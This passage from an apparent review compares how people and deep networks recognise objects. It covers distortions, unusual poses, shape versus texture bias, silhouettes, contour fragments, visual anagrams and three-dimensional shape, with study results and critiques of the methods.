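For example, suppose people get 95% of undistorted images right and 70% of blurred ones. The logits are 2.94 and 0.85. If the standard deviation is 0.7, the score is about −3. Any other distortion with a score of −3 counts as equally hard, however different it looks.

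A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups, from nearly undistorted images to images on which people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the most extreme group out of the comparison with networks, because people who are guessing have no consistent errors for a network to match. The 2021 benchmark had excluded conditions in which people scored below 20%, but averaged over the remaining levels of difficulty.

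Xu and colleagues compared networks with people using both kappa and misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A network with a ratio of 1 would be as similar to people as people are to one another by these measures.

On moderately hard images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On harder images the order reversed, and the kappa between convolutional networks and people fell to almost zero under heavy blur and noise. Models trained on images together with text, such as CLIP, were among the most human-like in their errors at both levels of difficulty. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

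The reversal may occur because severe distortions destroy the fine texture that convolutional networks depend on. However, these groups of networks differ in training as well as architecture, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Their transformer group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The reversal is better evidence against relying on a single overall ranking than for any conclusion about either architecture.

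### Objects in unusual poses

Turning an object in three dimensions leaves its surface sharp but can greatly change its outline and the visible arrangement of its parts. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to show familiar objects from many angles. Networks readily recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of all possible poses. Of the poses that one ImageNet-trained network misclassified, AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

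Later networks improved greatly. In a comparison of 37 networks, the best one, a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, failed on 14.5% of random poses. But these studies did not test people on the same images.

For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made 147 images of 51 objects, upright or rotated, without backgrounds. Each image came with two names to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering noise pattern. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit and took about two seconds per image. The researchers gave the same test to five networks that process only images and to seven models trained on images and text.

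| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With no time limit, rotation did not affect people's accuracy, but it lowered the image-only networks' accuracy by about 32 percentage points. At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly as those networks. This may help explain why networks had caught up with people on the 2021 benchmark, which limited people to 200 milliseconds and mostly used distortions that changed local detail rather than the object's overall structure.

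The choice of images exaggerates the gap between networks and people. Ollikka and colleagues selected 45 of the 96 rotated images because EfficientNet had failed on them, and networks tend to make the same errors. The gap was smaller but still substantial on the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet got right, where the other image-only networks averaged 80.0% and people with unlimited time scored nearly 100%. The wrong name in each pair was also one of EfficientNet's leading guesses, which probably made networks more likely than people to choose it.

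At 40 milliseconds, people and the networks had similar accuracy but made different errors. The image-only networks had a higher average kappa with one another than with people. Each kappa came from only 96 images, and each human set of answers combined three people, so the individual values are imprecise. The difference in averages was still statistically significant, and because the accuracies were nearly equal, it is unlikely to result from the limits that accuracy places on kappa. In one example, the networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people identified it correctly. People struggled with jellyfish, possibly because the shape they saw so briefly could also have been a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people relied more on overall structure and networks more on detail, but they did not vary structure and detail independently.

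### What people do with the extra time

Viewing time was not the only thing that changed when the time limit was lifted. The two names were on the screen from the start, and people had already seen the same images once. Neither difference affects the comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds, where accuracy on rotated objects rose by almost 19 points. Additional time therefore does seem to help, and Ollikka and colleagues consider three explanations:

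- People may simply need longer to collect the visual information. Some features reach the cortex later than others, and longer viewing helps to average out noise in the signal.
- Visual areas of the brain may need to exchange signals in both directions. Earlier research suggests that processing runs mainly forwards for the first 80 milliseconds or so, and that a noise pattern disrupts the feedback that follows. Such feedback could begin in a 150-millisecond exposure but not in a 40-millisecond one.
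- Visual areas may also work with other parts of the brain, including those that direct attention and eye movements, so that people can inspect one part of the object after another. This probably begins too late to explain the improvement by 150 milliseconds, but it could contribute to the further rise to 98.9%.

The experiment cannot separate the first two explanations, because a shorter exposure reduces both the information available and the time for feedback. Naming times also suggest that people do extra work on rotated objects. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that the time people need to recognise an everyday object grows in proportion to its rotation from upright, whereas a standard network takes the same time for every image. The paper proposes recurrent processing as the likely reason. The earlier CORnet-S result shows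 that recurrence does not automatically produce human-like errors, though that experiment did not involve unusual poses.

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one point of the accuracy of people who had unlimited time with these images. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that models of this kind may, like people, reconsider an image in light of the two names, or that their training data may have differed. The image-only networks could not reconsider an image this way, because they scored all 1,000 ImageNet classes without being given the two names.

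## Images that set shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both belong to a cat, so a correct answer does not show which one the observer used. Cue-conflict images separate the two by giving an object of one class the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An observer who calls this picture a cat has used its shape, and one who calls it an elephant has used its texture. Experiments with such images led to a widely repeated claim that people recognise objects by shape and convolutional networks by texture. Since 2025, researchers have challenged both the images and the conclusion.

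### Making the images and scoring the answers

The best-known cue-conflict images come from style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another with the help of a network already trained on photographs. The algorithm passes the cat photograph through this network and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. From the elephant skin it keeps only how strongly pairs of filters respond together, added up over the whole image:

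G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) × F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p. If one filter responds to grey and another to wrinkles, their entry in G is large when grey and wrinkles occur at the same positions, no matter where in the image those positions are. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses at each position resemble those of the cat image and its G resembles that of the elephant image.

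Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 500 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 300 / (300 + 200) = 60%, although it named the shape for only 30% of the images. The table compares it with two other hypothetical networks.

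| Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 500 | 60% |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| 300 | 75 | 625 | 80% |

The second network identifies each cue twice as often as the first but has the same shape bias. The third identifies the shape no more often than the first, and its shape bias is higher only because it identifies the texture less often.

### The original experiments

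Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested people and four ImageNet-trained networks on images in which shape and texture did not conflict. Both people and networks recognised nearly all of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. When the researchers reduced the photographs to black silhouettes or to edges, the networks did far worse than people. Either the networks needed texture, or they did badly on any image that looked unlike a photograph. Cue-conflict images look more like natural images, so they offered a way to distinguish between these explanations.

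The researchers combined the photographs with 48 texture images. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks classified every source image correctly. The researchers made five images for each pairing of 16 shape and 16 texture categories, 1,280 in total, and left the 80 whose shape and texture matched out of the analysis.

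Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked one of 16 category icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias, the percentage of answers that matched the shape after excluding those that matched neither shape nor texture, was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

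Two more groups of ten people were told to ignore either the texture or the shape. Those told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the first group had, and those told to ignore the shape still showed a substantial shape bias. The difference between people and networks is therefore unlikely to come only from people's choice of which property to name. In another control experiment, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

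### Training without useful textures

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether training images cause the preference for texture by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the object's shape mostly survives but texture no longer predicts the label. To check this, they trained a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

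A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, so the architecture does not force a network to prefer texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* attributes the usual preference for texture to the training images. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also examines data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training.

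The retrained network coped better than the standard one with almost every distortion tested, except blur, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A second version, trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs, reached 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues presented such gains as benefits of relying on shape. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the second version's shape bias at 22.9%, against 22.2% for the standard network, so a stronger preference for shape is unlikely to explain its slightly higher accuracy.

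A network with a higher shape bias is also not necessarily more sensitive to an object's overall form. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) presented a photograph alongside two synthetic images with the same local patterns in a scrambled arrangement, and asked which was most different. They determined the networks' choices from distances between final-layer representations. People chose the intact photograph 85.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a standard ResNet-50 and 52.6% for the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Guessing would give 33%. Training on repainted images taught the network to ignore style but did not make it better at detecting a scrambled object.

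Vision-language models, which combine images with language, have a higher shape bias than a standard ResNet-50, though well below that of people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases from about 53% to 74% for models that chose from a list of categories. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%.

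### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original test:

- The texture source also supplies colour and pieces of shape. A picture of many bottles contains bottle outlines.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is more texture than shape for a network to detect.
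- People answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Direct evidence supports the second objection. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background and retested 86 networks. Without any change to the networks, shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on repainted images raises it. The third objection is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict test with words in place of icons, so the size of any effect is unknown.

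Kim and colleagues found support for the first objection. They compared how well networks recognised each class in the cue-conflict images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and edges. If the textures contained no shape information, performance on texture should have been unrelated to performance on shape, but the two were correlated. Performance on the shape cue was related mainly to performance on edges, and not to recognition of whole silhouettes.

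The textures are also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both classes in each cue-conflict image, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. People may therefore have chosen shape partly because they could not identify the texture. If people also favour shape in other stimuli, the icons and unclear textures cannot explain the whole preference, but the 95.9% figure depends on these particular images.

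Kim and colleagues also object to counting only 16 categories. A network whose first choice among all 1,000 ImageNet labels is "rabbit" may receive credit for "cat" because rabbit is not on the shorter list. With all 1,000 labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% on the shorter list. This objection is weaker for comparisons with people, who also had to choose from 16 categories.

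### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy an observer loses when one feature is weakened, rather than setting features in conflict. They selected 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. A bilateral filter smoothed fine surface detail while preserving strong edges, and conversion to grey removed colour.

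Twenty people each saw one randomly chosen version of every image for 200 milliseconds, then picked a written category name or "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
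| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the images in more varied ways, more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture retained without local shape. Some other modern convolutional networks still did badly, including EfficientNet at 24%.

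The comparison between 28% and 80% is not quite fair, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used here left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced the network's performance more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could lower a network's performance for reasons unrelated to shape.

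Comparisons between people and networks are safer, since both were tested on the same alterations. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. A network can therefore depend more on local shape than on texture and still depend more on texture than people do. The ResNet-50's losses under the finer shuffle also fit the older view that networks depend heavily on local detail. Part of the dispute is over whether to call that detail texture or local shape, since a short piece of contour repeated across a surface could count as either.

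The results also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues applied the same alterations to ResNet-50 networks trained on medical and satellite images. Removing colour badly hurt the performance of most of the medical networks. Reducing texture was especially harmful for satellite images, where many classes, such as fields and residential areas, are largely repeating patterns.

### Testing clean cues separately

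Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. For shape, they isolated the object, blurred away its surface detail and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them, leaving out the outer boundary. Ten of the 20 categories have distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the other ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

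A network's score for each cue depends on where it ranks that cue's correct label among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The score is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth, and the average over all images is the network's sensitivity to that cue. ResNet-50 scored almost the same for shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), whereas the original test found a strong preference for texture, about 78%.

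A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected if the shape images require information from a larger area. The separate scores also show the weakness of the ratio. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. The strongest version tested raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the original cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%. But on the clean images, the same training made the network worse at recognising both shape and texture, lowering its sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.43 for shape and from 0.57 to 0.50 for texture.

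Kim and colleagues checked their benchmark by testing networks trained in ways that should encourage the use of shape. Shape preference rose after all four kinds of training, whereas a score based on Burgert and colleagues' method did not show the expected pattern. But this check is valid only if the training works as intended, and Wen and colleagues' results cast doubt on that for repainted images. Contour drawings also contain local shape, so a network may get better at recognising them without becoming more sensitive to overall arrangement.

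The choice of categories can also affect the results. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four kinds of training produced a significant shift. Because the shape and texture images come from different categories, a difference between the two scores may partly reflect how hard those categories are.

### Adding shading

Contours and filled silhouettes omit most of the shading that reveals an object's depth. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) restored this shading with computer models of 100 objects in ten categories. They rendered each object from 12 angles with each of 100 textures, producing 120,000 images with shading and shadows and 120,000 flat, textured silhouettes, all on a black background.

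| Observer and answer | Flat silhouettes | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| People, asked for the shape | 87% | 92% |
| Five networks, shape answers | 35% | 46% |
| Five networks, texture answers | 27% | 19% |

People and networks did different tasks. The 125 participants were told to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another, while each network gave one answer per image with no instruction about which cue to use. So the humans' 87% measures how well people can name a shape when asked, while the networks' 35% measures how often shape determined the answer.

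Cutler and colleagues respond that people would still be ahead if every texture answer counted as a correct shape answer, since the networks' shape and texture figures add up to only about 61%. This rules out that the networks recognised all the shapes people did and reported the texture instead, but it does not show how well they would do if the task required them to use shape.

Cutler and colleagues took a vision transformer that had classified 62% of the shaded images by shape and retrained only its final layer to ignore texture. Its accuracy rose to 97.7% on shaded images and reached 83.4% on flat silhouettes, which the retraining had not included. The earlier layers must already have contained much of the information needed to tell these shapes apart. However, the test used the same 100 objects as the retraining, and most of the shaded test images had been used in the retraining, so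 the results are weak evidence of how well the model would classify new objects.

Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for objects seen from unusual angles but made no difference for familiar angles. The networks improved with shading in both cases, by 12 percentage points for familiar angles and 8 for unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure and that networks treat it as another surface pattern. However, people were already 95% accurate for familiar angles, which left little room for improvement.

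ResNet-50 also showed a higher shape bias on the same images, at 56% on flat silhouettes and 69% with shading, compared with 22% on the original cue-conflict images. Adding repainted photographs to its training raised the figures by only two or three points. A network's shape bias therefore depends on the images used to measure it.

### Preference and ability

An observer's preference for shape or texture shows which cue determines its answer when the two conflict. This helps predict errors, for example on objects with unusual surfaces. In most photographs, however, shape and texture indicate the same class, and an observer can use both. An observer that strongly prefers one cue may still be excellent at using the other.

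People overwhelmingly chose shape in the original experiment, but they can also identify texture. When Cutler and colleagues asked people to name the textures on flat silhouettes, they were right 56% of the time, far above the 10% expected from guessing. Models can switch between cues even more completely. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on seven other conflicts, including pictures of one object overlaid with the name of another. Among Gemma-4-12B's answers that matched either cue, 6.6% followed the written word when the question was neutral and 98.7% did when the prompt directed the model to the word, so the neutral result was a very poor guide to whether the model could read.

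Counting answers also hides how close each decision was. A model that assigns 55% probability to one cue and 45% to the other on every image always gives the same kind of answer as a model that assigns 99% and 1%. The 2026 experiments therefore include a "cue fairness" score, which for two cues equals 1 minus the difference between their probabilities. The first model would score 0.90 and the second 0.02, although both would have a bias of 100%. A slight change in the image or the question could reverse the first model's preference without any change in what it can recognise.

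Measuring how well an observer can use shape or texture requires images that contain only one of the two cues and a task that depends on it. The observer may still fail because the images look unfamiliar, as may have happened with the silhouettes in 2018. For overall form, one solution is the visual anagram, in which the same image pieces form two different objects depending on their arrangement.

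## Recognition from overall form alone

In most photographs, an observer can name the object without using how its parts are arranged. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine tiles and shuffled them, people lost almost no accuracy and a basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy, since a dog's face that fits within one tile stays intact. The small difference between them may overstate the network's difficulty, because its answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability. A loss of confidence could therefore count as an error for the network, whereas people only had to click the right name.

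Such tests show how little humans and networks need global form (the overall arrangement of an object's outline and parts) when local detail is available. Other experiments use images in which only global form identifies the object.

### Scrambled and serrated silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on glass figurines and outline drawings. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000 possible labels. The networks were correct on only four of 80 images, although people had no trouble with the outlines.

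VGG-19 did better on solid black silhouettes, recognising 20 out of 40, but it recognised only seven when the same shapes were white on black and nine when they were red on white. For example, it recognised a black cannon but not a red one, for which its guesses included "fire engine". Baker and colleagues suggest that the network does better on black silhouettes because they resemble photographs taken against the light, some of which were probably in the training data.

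VGG-19's successes and errors led them to hypothesise that the network might be detecting short stretches of contour without registering how they were arranged. It recognised 13 of the 20 manufactured objects but only seven of the 20 animals. Manufactured objects often have a distinctive local curve, such as the claw of a hammer, while many animals differ mainly in their proportions. When the outline of a bear silhouette was simplified to mostly straight lines, people still saw a bear, but the network's leading guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

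To test this, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept most of the local curves. In the other, they kept the overall form and gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Ten students saw the scrambled versions, ten others saw the serrated ones, and all wrote down what each picture showed.

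| Silhouettes | People, one second | People, no time limit | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 95% | 6 of 6 |
| Parts scrambled | 28% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Edges serrated | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

The human results for intact silhouettes come from 24 other objects, shown to the first group. The 28% is the average across the six scrambled objects, though the paper's text gives 23% in one place. VGG-19 missed only one of the scrambled silhouettes, a shirt, for which it guessed "sweatshirt". On the serrated silhouettes, the correct label ranked 96th on average, and the network often guessed curly-haired dogs such as poodles, presumably because a jagged edge looks like fur.

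This contrast rests on six images and one network, and two features of the test exaggerate it. The network had five guesses per image, whereas people gave one answer. People could also decline to use a label, which a classifier cannot do. Every participant remarked that the scrambled pictures did not show real examples of the objects, and one, who had apparently recognised the parts quite well, described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". However, reluctance to name broken objects cannot explain the whole contrast, because nobody identified the scrambled hammer even with unlimited time.

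On average, the network gave the correct label a probability 2.26 times higher for intact silhouettes than for scrambled ones. Some of that difference may come from local contours that changed where the parts were cut and rejoined, so it is weak evidence that the network was sensitive to the arrangement of the parts.

The serrated silhouettes show that VGG-19's answers depend heavily on fine contour detail, but the network may still encode global form, since a misleading local cue could have overridden it. Baker and colleagues use the term "latency problem" for the possibility that a network encodes shape with no visible effect on its answers because other features dominate.

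### Halves joined the wrong way round

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested the same idea with a neater alteration. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the two halves. This kept each silhouette a single solid figure and preserved nearly all its local contours, but left the lower half facing the opposite way from the upper. The change made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks.

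Baker and Elder also tested networks whose training or architecture had been changed to make them more like the brain. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), none of these changes made the networks sensitive to how parts are arranged, and no network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial. Elder speculated that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

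Doshi and colleagues point out two limits of the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Both silhouette experiments have another limit, because they treat a network's correct answer on a broken object as a failure. Even a classifier that detected the error would have to choose one of its labels, and "bear" might still be the best label for a badly assembled bear.

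The odd-one-out test by Wen and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not require a label. A standard ResNet-50 picked out the intact photograph far more often than chance, though less often than people did. The result suggests that convolutional networks can detect a change in arrangement that does not affect the label they assign, although these images had far more internal detail than a silhouette.

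### Outlines broken into fragments

People can recognise an object from scattered pieces of its outline by linking them into one shape, an ability known as contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested this ability by breaking the outlines of objects into fragments and varying how much of each outline remained. The experiment included 50 people and 1,038 networks, according to *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026). The objects came from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. People saw heavily fragmented versions first, so they could not rely on having seen fuller ones.

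People remained highly accurate even when little of the outline was left. Most of the networks performed near chance, and adding more of the outline helped them much less than it helped people. The networks that came closest to people had trained on datasets of around five billion images.

The experiment also compared fragments that were short lines following the contour with fragments that were dots marking positions along it. Only the lines show the contour's direction at each point, which helps an observer work out which fragments belong together. People and the largest models both did better with the lines. Networks with a larger advantage for lines also tended to be more accurate overall.

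The paper's summary concludes that contour integration can emerge "purely through massive data exposure". The correlation with dataset size supports this, but familiarity with broken outlines could also explain it. A network trained on billions of web images may do well because it has seen many sketches, dotted outlines and connect-the-dots puzzles, just as earlier web-trained networks had probably already seen blur and noise. The advantage for lines over dots fits contour integration better, but lines are also more common than dots in drawings.

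A separate experiment shows that a convolutional network can learn contour integration without billions of images. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to detect a contour made of separate line elements. The networks learned to do this even though they lacked feedback connections and connections between units in the same layer, which many theories of human vision treat as essential for linking edges.

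For a human-like result, receptive fields had to widen gradually from layer to layer, and the further training had to concentrate on gentle curves, with a change in direction of about 20 degrees between elements. Networks trained that way became less accurate on sharper bends, much as people do. These results show that contour integration is possible without the missing connections. They do not show that the brain works without feedback, or that a network that detects such contours will use them to recognise objects.

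### The same pieces, two objects

Silhouettes and fragments look unlike ordinary photographs, so a network may fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar. Visual anagrams reduce this problem by keeping the surface detail. Each anagram consists of 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so a network cannot use colour or texture to tell the two images apart.

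Doshi and colleagues made the anagrams with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. At each step, the model predicted what noise to remove to make the current image look like a wolf, and what to remove to make a rearranged copy look like an elephant. The program moved the pieces of the second prediction back to their original positions, combined the two predictions and used the result to update the image. Repeating this gradually produced pieces that formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

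The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the observer names both objects correctly:

score = pairs with both images correct / all pairs

This rule prevents a network from scoring well on local cues. Suppose a network ignores the arrangement and calls both images a wolf. It classifies half of the images correctly but scores zero, because it never gets both members of a pair right. With nine categories, a network that guessed independently on each image would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, the score cannot rise merely because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

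Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Their scores ranged from almost zero to nearly the human level, and ImageNet accuracy predicted them poorly. The table shows three vision transformers.

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match images and text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
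| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |

The first two networks have the same basic architecture and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet SigLIP got both objects right in more than three times as many pairs as the other. The highest-scoring networks were trained with text or without labels. The scores are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, one for each ordered pairing of the nine categories, which would make each pair worth 1.4 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two high-scoring networks would therefore mean little, but the gap between the first two networks is far larger than that.

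The comparison does not show that the training objective alone produced the gap. SigLIP also learned from vastly more images than ImageNet contains, and many of them were probably paintings. The anagrams are paintings too, generated from a prompt for a "high-quality painting" with a simple black paint texture on a grey background. A network trained only on photographs may score lower because it fails to recognise some of these objects for reasons unrelated to their arrangement. Testing accuracy on ordinary, unscrambled paintings of the same nine categories would help separate those failures from failures to recognise the arrangement.

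Training on repainted photographs, training against deliberately misleading changes, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer all made networks favour shape over texture on cue-conflict images, but none of these methods raised the configural shape score much. Across all the networks, the score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so each measure accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

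Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, and a network might learn from these edges without using the object's overall form. To rule this out, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNet, a convolutional network that can use only small patches of the image. Its patches cross the borders between pieces, so it could use any clues there, but it performed at chance.

DINOv2 divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. To find the source of its success, the researchers then restricted which patches could exchange information. When they limited each patch in the middle layers to information from patches up to one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. The score hardly changed when they did the opposite, blocking the near neighbours and leaving only the more distant patches.

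Two steps cover 28 pixels, no more than half the width of an anagram piece, so the short-range exchange mostly takes place within a single piece. DINOv2 therefore seems to recognise the objects by relating widely separated parts of the image. Disruption alone is not a good explanation for the damage, because both restrictions put the network in a state that never occurred in training, but only one did serious damage. The transformer that scored 23.61% depended less on long-range exchange, apparently because of its training, since its architecture allowed such exchange.

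### Outline, inner detail and texture in one study

The leading networks come close to human results on anagrams, but not on every test of global form. In September 2026, a group led by Biyu He at the New York University Grossman School of Medicine published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report on the study, describes 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some were black silhouettes, which have an outline but no inner detail. Others showed a texture, such as fur, without a recognisable outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the inner detail but removed the usual overall outline.

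When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. None reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks varied widely in architecture and training, so the deficit is not limited to the older convolutional networks that Baker and colleagues tested.

The anagrams and silhouettes probably require different abilities. A wolf in an anagram has an eye, a muzzle and painted fur, and the network has to relate these parts to one another. A silhouette has no internal parts, so the observer must infer them from the outline. The silhouettes also came from 48 categories, compared with nine for the anagrams, which left more room for confusion. Südostschweiz attributes the networks' weakness to their reliance on local details and textures. A low score on silhouettes fits that explanation, but it would also be expected if the network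 had rarely seen silhouettes.

### Form in three dimensions

An object's outline changes as the viewer moves around it, so recognising it from a new angle requires some knowledge of its three-dimensional form. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*. Observers saw a small set of images showing one object from different viewpoints alongside a different object, and had to pick out the different one, with no naming required. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, while others were computer-generated nonsense shapes, where knowing object names doesn't help.

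Over 500 people completed about 35,000 trials on more than 2,000 image sets. They outperformed every network tested by a wide margin, including DINOv2 and CLIP. So a network can do well on visual anagrams and still be poor at matching a shape across viewpoints. Sets that were hard for networks were often hard for people too, and people spent longer on the difficult ones. As with objects in unusual poses, the gap may exist partly because a standard network cannot spend longer on a hard image. Networks developed in 2026, however, match people on three-dimensional shape.

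*Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* used point clouds, three-dimensional data that represent an object only by points on its surface, without texture or shading. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans* (2026), the study compared people with a convolution-based network and a transformer. The researchers reduced the number of points, distorted the local geometry and scrambled the parts.

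The transformer's results were closer to those of people, so removing texture from the input did not make the two networks equally human-like. The study attributes the transformer's closer match to hierarchical abstraction, in which a network summarises small groups of neighbouring points and then combines the summaries over larger and larger regions.

### An inability or an unused ability

Some networks cannot use global form. BagNet cannot relate a wolf's head to its legs because none of its units receives information from both, and training on more labelled photographs would not change that. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 do not have this restriction, because the receptive fields in their later layers cover much of the image. They may fail on silhouettes because they never learned to represent global form, or because they represent it to some extent but base their answers on something else.

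The retraining experiment by Cutler and colleagues supports the second possibility for a vision transformer. After they retrained only its last layer, the model classified most flat silhouettes correctly, but only for objects included in the retraining.

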